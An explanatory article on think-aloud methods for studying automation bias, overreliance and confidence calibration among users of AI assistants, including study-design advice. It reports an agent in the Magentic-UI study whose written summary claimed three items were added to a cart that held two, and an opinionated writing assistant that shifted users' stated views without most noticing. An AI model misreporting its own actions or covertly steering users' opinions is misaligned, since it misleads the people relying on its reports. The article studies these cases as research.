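# Think-aloud protocols for detecting miscalibrated confidence and automation bias in AI assistant users

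## Thinking aloud, confidence and automation bias

In a think-aloud protocol, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task, and researchers transcribe and analyse the recording. Psychologists developed the method to study problem solving, and software designers later adopted it to find out where people get stuck. Researchers now also use it to study people who work with AI assistants (chatbots, coding tools, and agents that carry out tasks on a computer), often to learn why someone accepts a wrong answer.

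In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser on the user's behalf. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown into an online cart. One participant, P5, added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's written account listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held two, and P5 read the account and believed it.

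If the only record of the session were a log of P5's clicks, it would show a finished run and a user who raised no objection. It would not show whether P5 never looked at the cart, looked and miscounted, or saw two items and assumed that the page was slow to update. A designer would want to know which happened, since a bigger cart icon helps with the first and does little for the last.

Another participant in the same study, P9, had asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. P9 said aloud that the agent was not on the official website, and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." P9 and P5 could look much the same in a click log, but P9's speech shows that P9 had seen a reason for doubt and went ahead anyway.

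An uncertainty signal is anything the user can see that suggests an output may be wrong, such as the unofficial website or the two-item cart. A user registers a signal when their speech or actions show that they have taken it in, and dismisses it if they then accept the output without checking. P9 dismissed a signal, but nothing in the published account indicates that P5 registered the mismatch.

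### From algebra puzzles to usability tests

A puzzle from the 1994 handbook *The Think Aloud Method* shows the method's original appeal. A father, mother and son are together 80 years old, the father is twice as old as the son, and the parents are the same age. One student sets up three equations and solves them. Another guesses that the father is 30, sees that the son would then be 20, rejects this as biologically implausible, and adjusts the guess until reaching 32, 32 and 16. Both students give the same answer, so a teacher who marked only the answers would not know that the second student had used no algebra.

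The handbook's second example is closer to the problem of checking AI output. A gas at 120 kilopascals expands slowly from 2 litres to 3 at constant temperature, so its new pressure is 120 × 2 / 3 = 80 kilopascals. The formula holds only for a closed system. A student who writes "80" may have confirmed that condition or may have used the first formula they found that included pressure, and the written answer doesn't show which. Similarly, when someone clicks "accept" on a correct AI answer, the click doesn't show whether they checked it.

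For much of the twentieth century, psychologists were wary of people's reports of their own thinking. Behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable behaviour, had discredited introspection, and many researchers counted anything participants said about their own thinking as introspection. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, pointed out that this was inconsistent, because experimenters accepted a participant's spoken "yes" as hard data but discarded what the same person said while reaching that answer. They proposed treating everything participants said as data, on a par with response times or eye movements, and explaining it with a model of how people produce it. In that model, people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to at that moment in short-term memory. The model does not assume that speech gives a direct view of the mind, and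 it implies limits on what people can report.

Ericsson and Simon also separated two procedures by their timing. In concurrent think-aloud the participant speaks during the task. In retrospective think-aloud the participant speaks afterwards, often while watching a replay. Talking may alter how a person works, and memory fades, so each has its cost. (The general name for a change in behaviour caused by the act of measuring it is reactivity.)

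Developers of "expert systems", programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, also used the method. They found that specialists often could not explain how they did their work when asked directly, but revealed more of it when solving real cases aloud. Clayton Lewis, then at IBM, brought the technique into usability testing in 1982, and *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, an international survey of practitioners, reports that the field regards it as the "gold standard" for evaluating usability. Usability testers interrupt with questions more often than Ericsson and Simon would have allowed, and most think-aloud work on AI tools comes from this looser tradition.

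### Telemetry and agent traces

Telemetry, or logs, means automatic records of users' prompts, clicks, approvals, edits and timings. It can cover thousands of people in their ordinary work without an observer, which no think-aloud study can match, but it doesn't record why people did what they did.

An agent trace is the record of plans, actions, summaries and screenshots that an agent shows its user. In Magentic-UI, one panel describes the plan and each action in text, and a second panel shows the live browser and stored screenshots. Software may save traces alongside telemetry, which is about the user, and people call both "logs". The distinction matters in practice because the trace of P5's session contained the false statement about three items, and a researcher who later read that trace as an accurate history would repeat P5's mistake.

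### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own judgement. Research on it predates chatbots and draws heavily on aviation and other monitoring work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes two forms of this bias. Users overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice.

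Automation bias can lead to omission errors and commission errors. Suppose a pharmacy's software checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and misses one. A pharmacist who would have caught it unaided makes an omission error by seeing no alert and handing over the drugs. In a commission error, the software recommends a dose that is far too high, and the pharmacist dispenses it although the patient's chart shows failing kidneys.

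With AI assistants, the two can be hard to tell apart. In another Magentic-UI task, participants asked the agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and in most of the failed runs it never scrolled down to the appetizer section. A user who accepts the resulting list has both acted on wrong output and missed a gap that nothing flagged.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why people follow bad advice from automated systems in general: they overlook the cues that point to an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. They also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effort result suggests that an uncorrected error may not always show deference,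 since some participants may have doubted the suggestion but not thought it worth the trouble to correct.

Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, whatever the cause. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, separate from feelings or attitudes, and list automation bias as only one possible explanation. Others include complacency, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool), smooth interfaces that never prompt users to pause, and employers who present the AI as an authority. Lack of time or knowledge can also cause it.

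P1 in the Magentic-UI study illustrates the difference between overreliance and automation bias. The agent found five of the six tuna recipes. P1 noticed that one was missing and decided that five were "probably good enough". Scored by outcome, this is overreliance, because P1 accepted an incomplete answer to a request for all of them, but it is hard to see any bias in the decision. A person can also defer to a system against good evidence when the system happens to be right. This is automation bias without overreliance, and a study that counts only accepted errors will miss it.

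P9's remark, "I'm just gonna trust it," is harder to classify. It sounds like automation bias, but the study had participants run three tasks at once, so P9 may simply have been busy. The remark narrows the possible explanations but isn't enough to choose between them.

Researchers can count overreliance only if they know which outputs are wrong. Many studies therefore use seeded errors, which are known mistakes that researchers either insert into a task or look for when choosing one.

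### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a reviewer passes fifty AI answers as correct, each with 80% confidence, about forty should be correct. If only thirty are, the reviewer is overconfident, and if forty-eight are, the reviewer is underconfident. Both are forms of miscalibrated confidence. A single mistake does not show miscalibration, because a well-calibrated person who is 80% sure should still be wrong about one time in five.

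The word "confidence" has several meanings in this area, and users will mix them when thinking aloud. "I'd put money on that" expresses the user's confidence in their own verdict on one output. "It's usually good at this" expresses trust in the system, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations. "It sounds pretty sure" refers to the confidence that the model expresses, through a number or through tone. These can differ. For example, a lawyer may trust a research tool in general but doubt one case citation that the tool presented without hedging.

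Trust does not reliably predict acceptance either. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, so a user who has little trust in a system may still accept much of its output. The model's tone is a poor guide to how much the user should doubt it. In the same 2025 paper, they describe language models as often defaulting to confident, fluent prose while being unable to express uncertainty reliably.

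Users' confidence in their verdicts can rise without any gain in accuracy. In a later experiment, also with twelve participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. This increase in confidence was large, at 0.85 standard deviations. With so few participants, the exact figure deserves little weight, but the direction of the effect is still worrying because users who feel sure have less reason to look again.

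### Signs that an output may be wrong

Some uncertainty signals are labelled as warnings, while others are visible but inform users only if they infer what the signals mean.

| Setting | Shown as a warning or query | Visible, but left to the user to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | A hedge; a low confidence score | Two statements that contradict each other; a broken link; a source that does not support the claim |
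| Code | A failing test; a compiler warning | A call to a function that does not exist; an edit to a file that the request never mentioned |
| Agent runs | A clarifying question; a notice that a step failed | An unofficial website; an estimate in place of a missing figure; a trace that disagrees with the browser |

The aquarium task had both kinds of signal. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In six of the twelve runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

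Think-aloud evidence can add the most in the right-hand column. A log can record that the software displayed a warning, but not that a user knows the aquarium runs its own ticket site and finds it odd that the agent is on a different site.

### Oversight as a legal duty

Many AI products depend on a person to catch mistakes. Magentic-UI, for instance, asks for approval before any action it cannot undo. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, so its definition combines a cause, automatic reliance, with an outcome, excessive reliance.

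The duty covers a limited set of uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples.

It also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. One reason was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), last updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only that month.

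Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They see a mismatch because the duty falls on providers, the companies that build the systems, while the bias occurs at deployers, the organisations that use them, where workload and management also shape it. They also expect enforcement to be hard, because proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and for many decisions this can't be known.

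## What people can report about their thinking, and whether speaking changes it

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that it would be easy to prove that automation bias distorted a decision. A recording of the overseer saying "that looks wrong, but I'll approve it" might help, but how much depends on whether people can report their own thinking accurately and whether this overseer would have decided the same way in silence.

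### How a thought reaches speech

Ericsson and Simon start from a simple model of memory. The senses take in far more than anyone can use, and only what a person attends to enters short-term memory. Short-term memory holds just a handful of familiar items, and newer items soon replace older ones. Some items also reach long-term memory, but storing a new one takes about eight to ten seconds of processing. Thinking aloud draws on short-term memory, so people cannot voice what never entered it. They can still report an item that has left short-term memory if they stored it in long-term memory and can retrieve it.

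People who multiply 17 by 45 in their head can report the steps, because intermediate results such as 315 pass through short-term memory. When they add 3 and 4, they can report only the answer, which comes straight from long-term memory. Recognising a face also leaves no steps to report. Practice can have the same effect on a skill, so an experienced programmer may see at a glance that a suggested line of code is bad but be unable to say how they know. However, Ericsson and Simon (1998) report in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that experts who think aloud still voice planning, evaluation and reasoning.

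Ericsson and Simon (1980) sort verbal reports into three levels by how much mental work comes between attending to something and saying it. At Level 1 the thought is already in words, as when a user reads an agent's summary and mutters "three items added". At Level 2 the person must put something nonverbal into words. For example, a user looks at a picture of a shopping cart and says "there's only two things in there". This takes a little time and effort, but they do not expect it to change what the person attends to. At Level 3 the person must select from their thoughts or work something out before speaking. "I trust it because it usually gets these right" will often be a Level 3 report.

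The instruction "explain why you trust this" belongs to Level 3 because the user may have accepted the answer without thinking about trust. Short-term memory would then hold no reason to report, so the user would have to look back at their own behaviour and come up with one, which brings new information to mind in the middle of the task. A user who had been thinking "those figures match mine" could have said so without being asked.

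The instruction "tell me whenever you notice something that might be wrong" is also Level 3. In one experiment, drivers reported every traffic hazard they perceived. Ericsson and Simon classified this as Level 3 because the drivers had to keep comparing what they saw with the category "hazard". A user given a similar instruction looks for mistakes in a way that ordinary users do not.

The wording of a question also affects how reliable the answer is as evidence. A user can say yes to "Did you notice that the website was unofficial?" without having noticed. "Did you notice anything about the website?" reveals less but still suggests there was something to notice. P9's unprompted remark that the agent was not on the official aquarium site is better evidence than an answer to either question would have been.

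### Missing thoughts and invented thoughts

A verbal report can leave out thoughts the person had or include thoughts they did not have. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, consider invented thoughts the more serious problem in most cases, because researchers analyse them as if they were real. In research on automation bias, missing thoughts can be as serious, because a researcher who wants to say that a user overlooked a signal has to infer this from the user not mentioning it.

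According to Ericsson and Simon, a thought may go unreported because the person never attended to the information, attended to it without saying so, or forgot it before speaking. The second cause is a particular problem here because it depends on the task. People tend to stop talking when their work gets hard, which is often when they are judging a doubtful output. They also tend not to voice a thought that leads straight to an action. The psychologist Karl Duncker observed this in problem solvers, and Adriaan de Groot observed something similar in chess grandmasters. A user who spots an odd figure and immediately clicks through to its source may never mention the figure, although the click log would show the check.

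Users may therefore have seen a signal that they don't mention. P5, for instance, may have seen the two items in the pizza cart and lost the thought a second later. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning*, a study of students' think-aloud recordings, makes the same point about long silences, attributing them to either heavy mental load or highly practised activity. Duncker's rule was that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". By that rule, the signals users mention give a minimum for how many they registered, and researchers cannot assume that the rest were overlooked.

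### Knowing a thought and knowing its cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, raised the more basic objection that people cannot observe the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

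They also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Those who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that one instead.

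Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who have to name a cause choose one that seems plausible, using theories that most people around them share, rather than consulting a memory of what happened in their minds. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had participants judge a woman from a written portfolio and then say how much factors such as her looks had affected their judgements. People who had not seen the portfolio guessed how such factors would affect someone. Participants' reports of what affected how much they liked her correlated 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses but –0.31 with the factors' real effects. Both groups were almost perfectly accurate about how the factors affected judgements of her intelligence, so the participants seem to have been right only where the shared theory was right.

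A user might say "I accepted it because it gave sources," but someone who had never used the assistant might suggest the same reason. Researchers could therefore describe the task to outsiders, ask them why a user would accept the output, and check whether users' own reasons fit their behaviour better than the outsiders' guesses do.

Ericsson and Simon replied that reporting a thought is different from explaining a cause. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do, which is what thinking aloud collects. Many of the experiments they reviewed instead asked participants for causes, often after a delay. Participants could not have answered some of the questions from memory, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group. Even in Maier's experiment, every participant who described more than one step in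 reaching the solution did report the hint.

There is also good evidence that what people say during a task matches what they do. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants stated a rule before placing each card, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The reply is convincing about thoughts, but it mostly doesn't answer the objection about causes. P9's remark about the unofficial website reports what P9 was attending to, and there is little reason to doubt it. "I'm just gonna trust it" reports a decision. If P9 had added "because the page looks professional", that would have been a theory about what led to the decision, and it might have been wrong.

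### Influence that users do not notice

Users of AI writing tools can also fail to notice bias in the suggestions they receive. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote social media posts with an assistant set up to favour one side of a debate. The assistant affected the opinions expressed throughout the posts. Most users still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed the slant.

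Failing to notice a slant is slightly different from being unaware of its influence, and a slant towards one's own view is hard to see. Still, everything one of these writers said in a recording could be accurate ("good point, I'll keep that") without revealing that the assistant had shifted the view expressed in the post. Researchers can detect this influence by comparing groups who worked with different assistants, or with none.

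Interviews alone are weaker evidence. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control of their text while accepting opinionated suggestions. One denied having been influenced, and may have been right, but several others recognised that accepting suggestions could take their writing in a direction they had not intended.

Text comparison can show influence that a writer does not mention. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) measured how closely people's answers resembled an AI suggestion. People who had seen a suggestion wrote answers closer to it in wording, structure and attitude to particular aspects of the topic, although the result for overall meaning was less consistent. Seeing a complete answer had a stronger effect than seeing an outline. In a follow-up, participants thought aloud while a live display showed how similar their text was to the AI's, and they used the display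 to decide when to paraphrase. Because the display changed what they wrote, it could not serve as a neutral measure of how much people borrow.

### Speaking during the task or afterwards

Russo and colleagues compared concurrent and retrospective reports from 24 students on four kinds of problem: adding three-digit numbers mentally, solving anagrams, choosing between two gambles, and completing visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices. Students either spoke while solving a problem or solved it silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards. Those reporting afterwards saw only their answer, the original problem, or the problem with a replay of their own eye movements.

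Students forgot a great deal, even over such short delays. On Raven's matrices, they made 17.7 statements per puzzle when speaking during the task, but 4.6 when they reported afterwards with just their answer in front of them. In mental addition, they left out early steps more often than final ones (82% against 30%). If this holds for users of AI assistants, they will tend to remember their verdict on an answer and forget that they glanced at a warning first.

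The eye-movement replay restored the amount of talk on Raven's matrices, to 15 statements per puzzle, but statements about what the students perceived fell from 6.9 to 1.2. This was partly because students were instructed to explain why they had looked where they did, which the researchers themselves considered improper. The drop is still a concern for studies of AI users, where a statement about something on the screen is often the evidence that a user noticed a signal.

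Students may also have invented thoughts. Those who saw an addition problem again after solving it reported more thoughts than those who spoke while solving it (13.3 against 10.1). Russo and colleagues suspected that seeing the problem again let students reconstruct their reasoning instead of remembering it. Alternatively, the students who spoke may have been too busy adding in their heads to report every thought. Replaying an agent session could also lead users to reconstruct their thoughts. A user might notice the two-item cart for the first time in the replay and sincerely believe that they had noticed it during the task.

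Pressing people for an explanation makes their reports less accurate. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who played a wheel-of-fortune game in which certain patterns signalled a win. He could predict the wins but said he did not know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters insisted, he gave a description that did not match the patterns he had seen. An interviewer who keeps asking why a user accepted an AI assistant's answer may also get an inaccurate explanation.

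Retrospective reports can still be accurate if researchers collect them soon afterward and ask about particular moments. In one learning experiment, participants looking back correctly described the basis for their choices in more than 90% of trial sequences. So it is much better to ask "What were you thinking when this page opened?" right after the task than "How do you usually decide whether to trust it?"

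### Whether talking changes the result

The largest test of reactivity is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* It combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = –0.03), accounting for less than 0.1% of the variation. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did significantly better than people who worked silently. Every kind of verbal report tended to slow people down.

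Russo and colleagues found that speaking had no significant effect on accuracy across their four tasks combined, but it had large effects, in opposite directions, on two of them.

| Task | Prediction from Ericsson and Simon's theory | Accuracy when speaking | Typical time per correct answer, silent → speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | Possible change | 14 percentage points lower | 14.8 → 15.9 seconds |
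| Anagrams | No change | No reliable change | 14.2 → 20.4 seconds |
| Choosing between gambles | No change | 20 percentage points higher | 33.8 → 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possible change | No reliable change | 35.8 → 38.4 seconds |

Only six students did each task under each condition, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The result for gambles matters most here. Students had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, for example between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The second is slightly better, at about $2.32 to $2.21, but it is tempting to guess instead of calculating. Russo and colleagues speculate that students tried harder because they knew others would hear their mistakes. Checking an AI answer is also tedious and easy to skip, and users who are thinking aloud know that the researcher will hear them skip it. The near-zero average is therefore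 less reassuring for studies of AI users than it first appears.

The effect of thinking aloud can also depend on age. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, describes an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. Younger adults did not benefit, and neither group's scores changed on three other tasks.

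Retrospective reports do not avoid the problem entirely. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, accuracy also changed on some tasks when students worked silently but knew they would have to report their thoughts afterwards. The students may have tried harder or deliberately memorised something to say.

One comparison gives weak evidence that thinking aloud does not affect confidence judgments. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* reports two studies, only the second of which used thinking aloud. The two groups did not differ reliably in their performance on the test items they shared or in how accurately they judged their own performance. But participants were not randomly assigned to the groups, so other differences between the groups could have masked an effect.

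In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) used thinking aloud to study whether people who give a tempting wrong answer have stopped to think about it, a problem close to overreliance. Their 201 participants answered ten trick questions, such as which place you are in after passing the runner in second place. (The tempting answer is first, and the correct one is second.) They counted a participant as reflecting if the person could be heard reconsidering an answer or giving a reason for or against one.

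Most tempting wrong answers showed no sign of reflection (71.5% in the first study and 75.8% in the second). The rest came from people who had shown some sign of reflecting. One participant wondered aloud whether the question was a trick and still answered "1st". Researchers studying AI users should expect a similar mixture, with some people accepting a wrong output after doubting it. The method may exaggerate the share of unreflective answers, because people who reflected silently were counted as unreflective.

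Byrd and colleagues included a silent group in their first study and found no sign that speaking changed the number of tempting wrong answers or correct answers, but the study's 99 participants were too few to rule out a modest effect. The silent participants also worked in front of a researcher. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of speech, but it means the comparison cannot show how being watched affected either group.

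### Confidence ratings can change confidence

Researchers who want to measure calibration usually ask people how confident they are after each answer. Double and Birney review evidence that asking can alter performance too. In one of their experiments, people who rated their confidence after each problem in Raven's matrices did better than people who did not. In a second experiment, with older adults, giving ratings helped those who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt those who were not, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability.

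The word "confident" seems to be part of the cause. Ratings had a similar effect when participants rated how confident they were about something irrelevant (that two squares were the same colour), but not when the irrelevant rating avoided the word. Replacing "confident" with "likely" also weakened the effect. Double and Birney suggest that the word makes people think about how good they generally are at such tasks. In another experiment, people who had given ratings throughout judged their overall performance less accurately at the end, and their final judgements stayed closer to their initial predictions.

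Most of the clear effects come from reasoning tests, and studies using general knowledge questions and word puzzles found little or no effect. Judging whether an AI's argument holds up is a reasoning task, so confidence ratings could affect it too. Asking "How confident are you?" after every AI answer may widen the gap between self-assured and hesitant users, and researchers may then report that gap as a finding. "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" is probably a safer question, and leaving the ratings out for some participants would show whether they affect the results.

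### When asking for reasons reduces the bias

Asking people for reasons is riskier than asking them to think aloud, because it can improve the behaviour under study. Ericsson and Simon argue that people who must explain themselves use more orderly and rigorous strategies because these are easier to describe. They cite an experiment in which students who had to explain material to themselves understood and remembered it better than a comparison group.

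Asking professionals to explain their thinking can also change how they make judgments. In a study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, clinical psychologists judged patient profiles while an experimenter asked for more explanation whenever a profile seemed to need it. The psychologists took two or three times as long as when they worked silently, and the way they weighed the information appeared to change. If clinicians judged AI advice under the same conditions, their acceptance rate might be a poor guide to how often they accept such advice in ordinary work.

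Designers sometimes interrupt users on purpose with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes them think before they accept advice, such as writing down their own answer first. A researcher who asks "Why do you trust this?" just before the user clicks "accept" can have much the same effect, and so may reduce the reliance the study is meant to measure.

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, adds to the effect. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim in which participants predicted other people's personalities. Those who were publicly accountable thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately than those who were anonymous. Even a researcher on the telephone may have some influence. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, lists as a limitation that physicians who thought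 aloud to a researcher may have said what they believed would sound good.

The bias could also go the other way. The prompt "Explain why you trust this" assumes the user trusts the output, and coming up with three good reasons may make the user harder to dissuade. "Is there anything you'd want to check?" implies there may be reason for doubt. None of these experiments measured how often people accept wrong AI output, so they don't show the size or direction of the effect on reliance.

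A direct test would randomly assign users to work silently, to think aloud without further questions, or to think aloud and give reasons. All three groups would use the same assistant on the same tasks, with the same seeded errors and a researcher present. The main measure would be how often each group accepted wrong outputs. Researchers would also need to count rejections of correct outputs, because speaking might make people more suspicious of every output without helping them tell correct ones from wrong ones.

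Researchers testing whether thinking aloud changes reliance on AI would also have to decide whether to set a deadline. Russo and colleagues treat slower work as a minor side effect, but lack of time is a cause of overreliance. Speakers may check less under a fixed deadline because talking takes time, and may check more than they would at work if there is no deadline. Running the test with and without a deadline would separate these effects.

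Such a test needs far more people than a typical think-aloud study. Suppose that silent users accept half of the seeded errors and each person meets only one. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% among those who think aloud, at the usual 5% significance level. Showing each person several errors would reduce that number, though not proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Nobody has to transcribe the recordings to count which outputs people accepted, so a study of this size is more manageable than it sounds.

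## Designing a session that can separate automation bias from other causes

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI assistant may be deferring to it. They may also lack the knowledge to see the error, think a check isn't worth the time, or not regard the answer as wrong. Researchers can rarely tell which from one person's recording, so they need tasks and comparison groups for which these explanations predict different results.

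Suppose an insurer's claims handlers use an AI assistant to look up policy terms. A handler asks what excess (the part of the loss that the customer pays) applies to a water-damage claim, and the assistant gives a figure and a link to the policy. The insurer wants to know why handlers sometimes pass on wrong figures.

### Recruitment and framing

Participants should be people who do the tested kind of task in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who judged matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies of experts working in their own field found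 much weaker evidence of bias. The studies are few and mixed, but the pattern makes sense because people who earn more by finishing quickly have little reason to check the AI's answers, so their acceptance may show only indifference rather than automation bias.

Participants need to know that the assistant can be wrong, but the researcher should not make finding errors the point of the session by saying, for example, "We're studying whether people trust AI too much." A more neutral introduction would be "We're trying out an assistant that looks up policy terms. It's usually right, but not always. Please handle these claims as you would at work."

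Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave participants a stronger warning. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs with simulated software. They told the students that the software was under development and that its alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them always to double-check the alerts in a built-in drug reference. The errors that followed are more striking because the students had no grounds to think the alerts infallible. But the warning probably also made them check more than they would on a ward, so an insurer interested in everyday behaviour should leave it out. Whether or not researchers give a warning, they should explain any planted errors to participants afterwards.

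### Practice at speaking

In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013), 16 people thought aloud while they worked out four-digit codes, and 16 others did the same puzzles without being told to speak. The speakers first practised on four small tasks: multiplying 11 by 12, counting the windows in a friend's home, naming 20 animals, and taking a pen apart and putting it back together.

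None of these practice tasks resembles the main one, which helps because practising on a faulty AI answer would show participants what the researcher is looking for. The instruction can be short: "Please say whatever you're thinking as you work. You don't need to explain it to me." The second sentence discourages explaining, which can change how people work.

### Tasks with known errors

A useful task set contains four kinds of output.

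| | No visible signal | Visible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right excess, with a working link | The right excess, with a broken link |
| Wrong answer | £250 throughout, though the policy says £500 | £250 in the first line and £500 in the last |

Wrong answers with no visible sign of error show how often handlers check routinely. Accepting one is overreliance but only weak evidence of automation bias, because nothing on the screen contradicted the assistant. When an answer gives two conflicting figures, the handler has a reason to doubt it, and the recording may show how they interpreted the conflict.

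Researchers can easily forget to include the correct answers with broken links. Without them, participants could learn that any oddity means an error, and researchers could not tell good judgement from blanket suspicion.

Seeded errors have to be beyond reasonable dispute. Lyell and colleagues wrote their cases with advice from doctors and pharmacists. Each case included one drug that the patient should never receive, and the other drugs were clearly safe. The size of the errors matters too, because the overall catch rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that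 were four points off.

The share of wrong answers should be close to what handlers see at work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when an agent should stop for the user's confirmation, recommends estimating error rates from real use, since benchmark scores can be too optimistic. A handler could work through 20 answers in about an hour. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, two of those answers would be wrong, one with a visible signal and one without. Twenty-four handlers would then produce only 24 encounters with a signalled error. Making half of the answers wrong would produce five times as many, but the error rate would no longer be realistic.

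People become more careful after seeing errors, which complicates the session design. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

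Everyone in that experiment learned which attempts had failed, but participants in a think-aloud study learn only from the errors they catch. A high error rate would therefore make attentive participants warier and leave the others as trusting as before, so the study would exaggerate the difference between them. Researchers can limit this by giving no feedback until the end, varying where the errors fall, and analysing each person's first wrong answer separately.

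### Reminders and confidence ratings

Hertzum and Holmegaard's experimenter stayed silent unless a participant stopped talking for more than 30 seconds, and then said only "keep talking". Using a timer is better than relying on the researcher's judgement of when to give a reminder. If reminders tend to come when a handler is staring at a wrong answer, handlers may take the next one as a hint that the answer is wrong.

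Speaking also slowed participants' responses to on-screen interruptions, from 3.38 to 3.71 seconds on average. If a handler takes slightly longer than usual to respond to a pop-up warning from the assistant, the cause may be the talking rather than doubt about the answer.

Researchers should ask for a confidence rating right after the handler settles on a figure: "How likely is it that the figure you're sending is correct, from 0 to 100%?" Asking before the decision encourages the handler to recheck the figure, while asking at the end of the session relies on memory. Researchers should ask after every answer, right or wrong, so that being asked doesn't hint that the answer is wrong.

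It may also help to ask handlers for their own answer before they see the assistant's. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, final agreement with an AI doesn't distinguish people who relied on it from people who had already reached the same view. With a first answer recorded, researchers can count how often people switch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this method with medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments made with AI advice, the experts changed their estimates 67 times from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The study counted only the 38 as automation bias, about 7% of the assessments.

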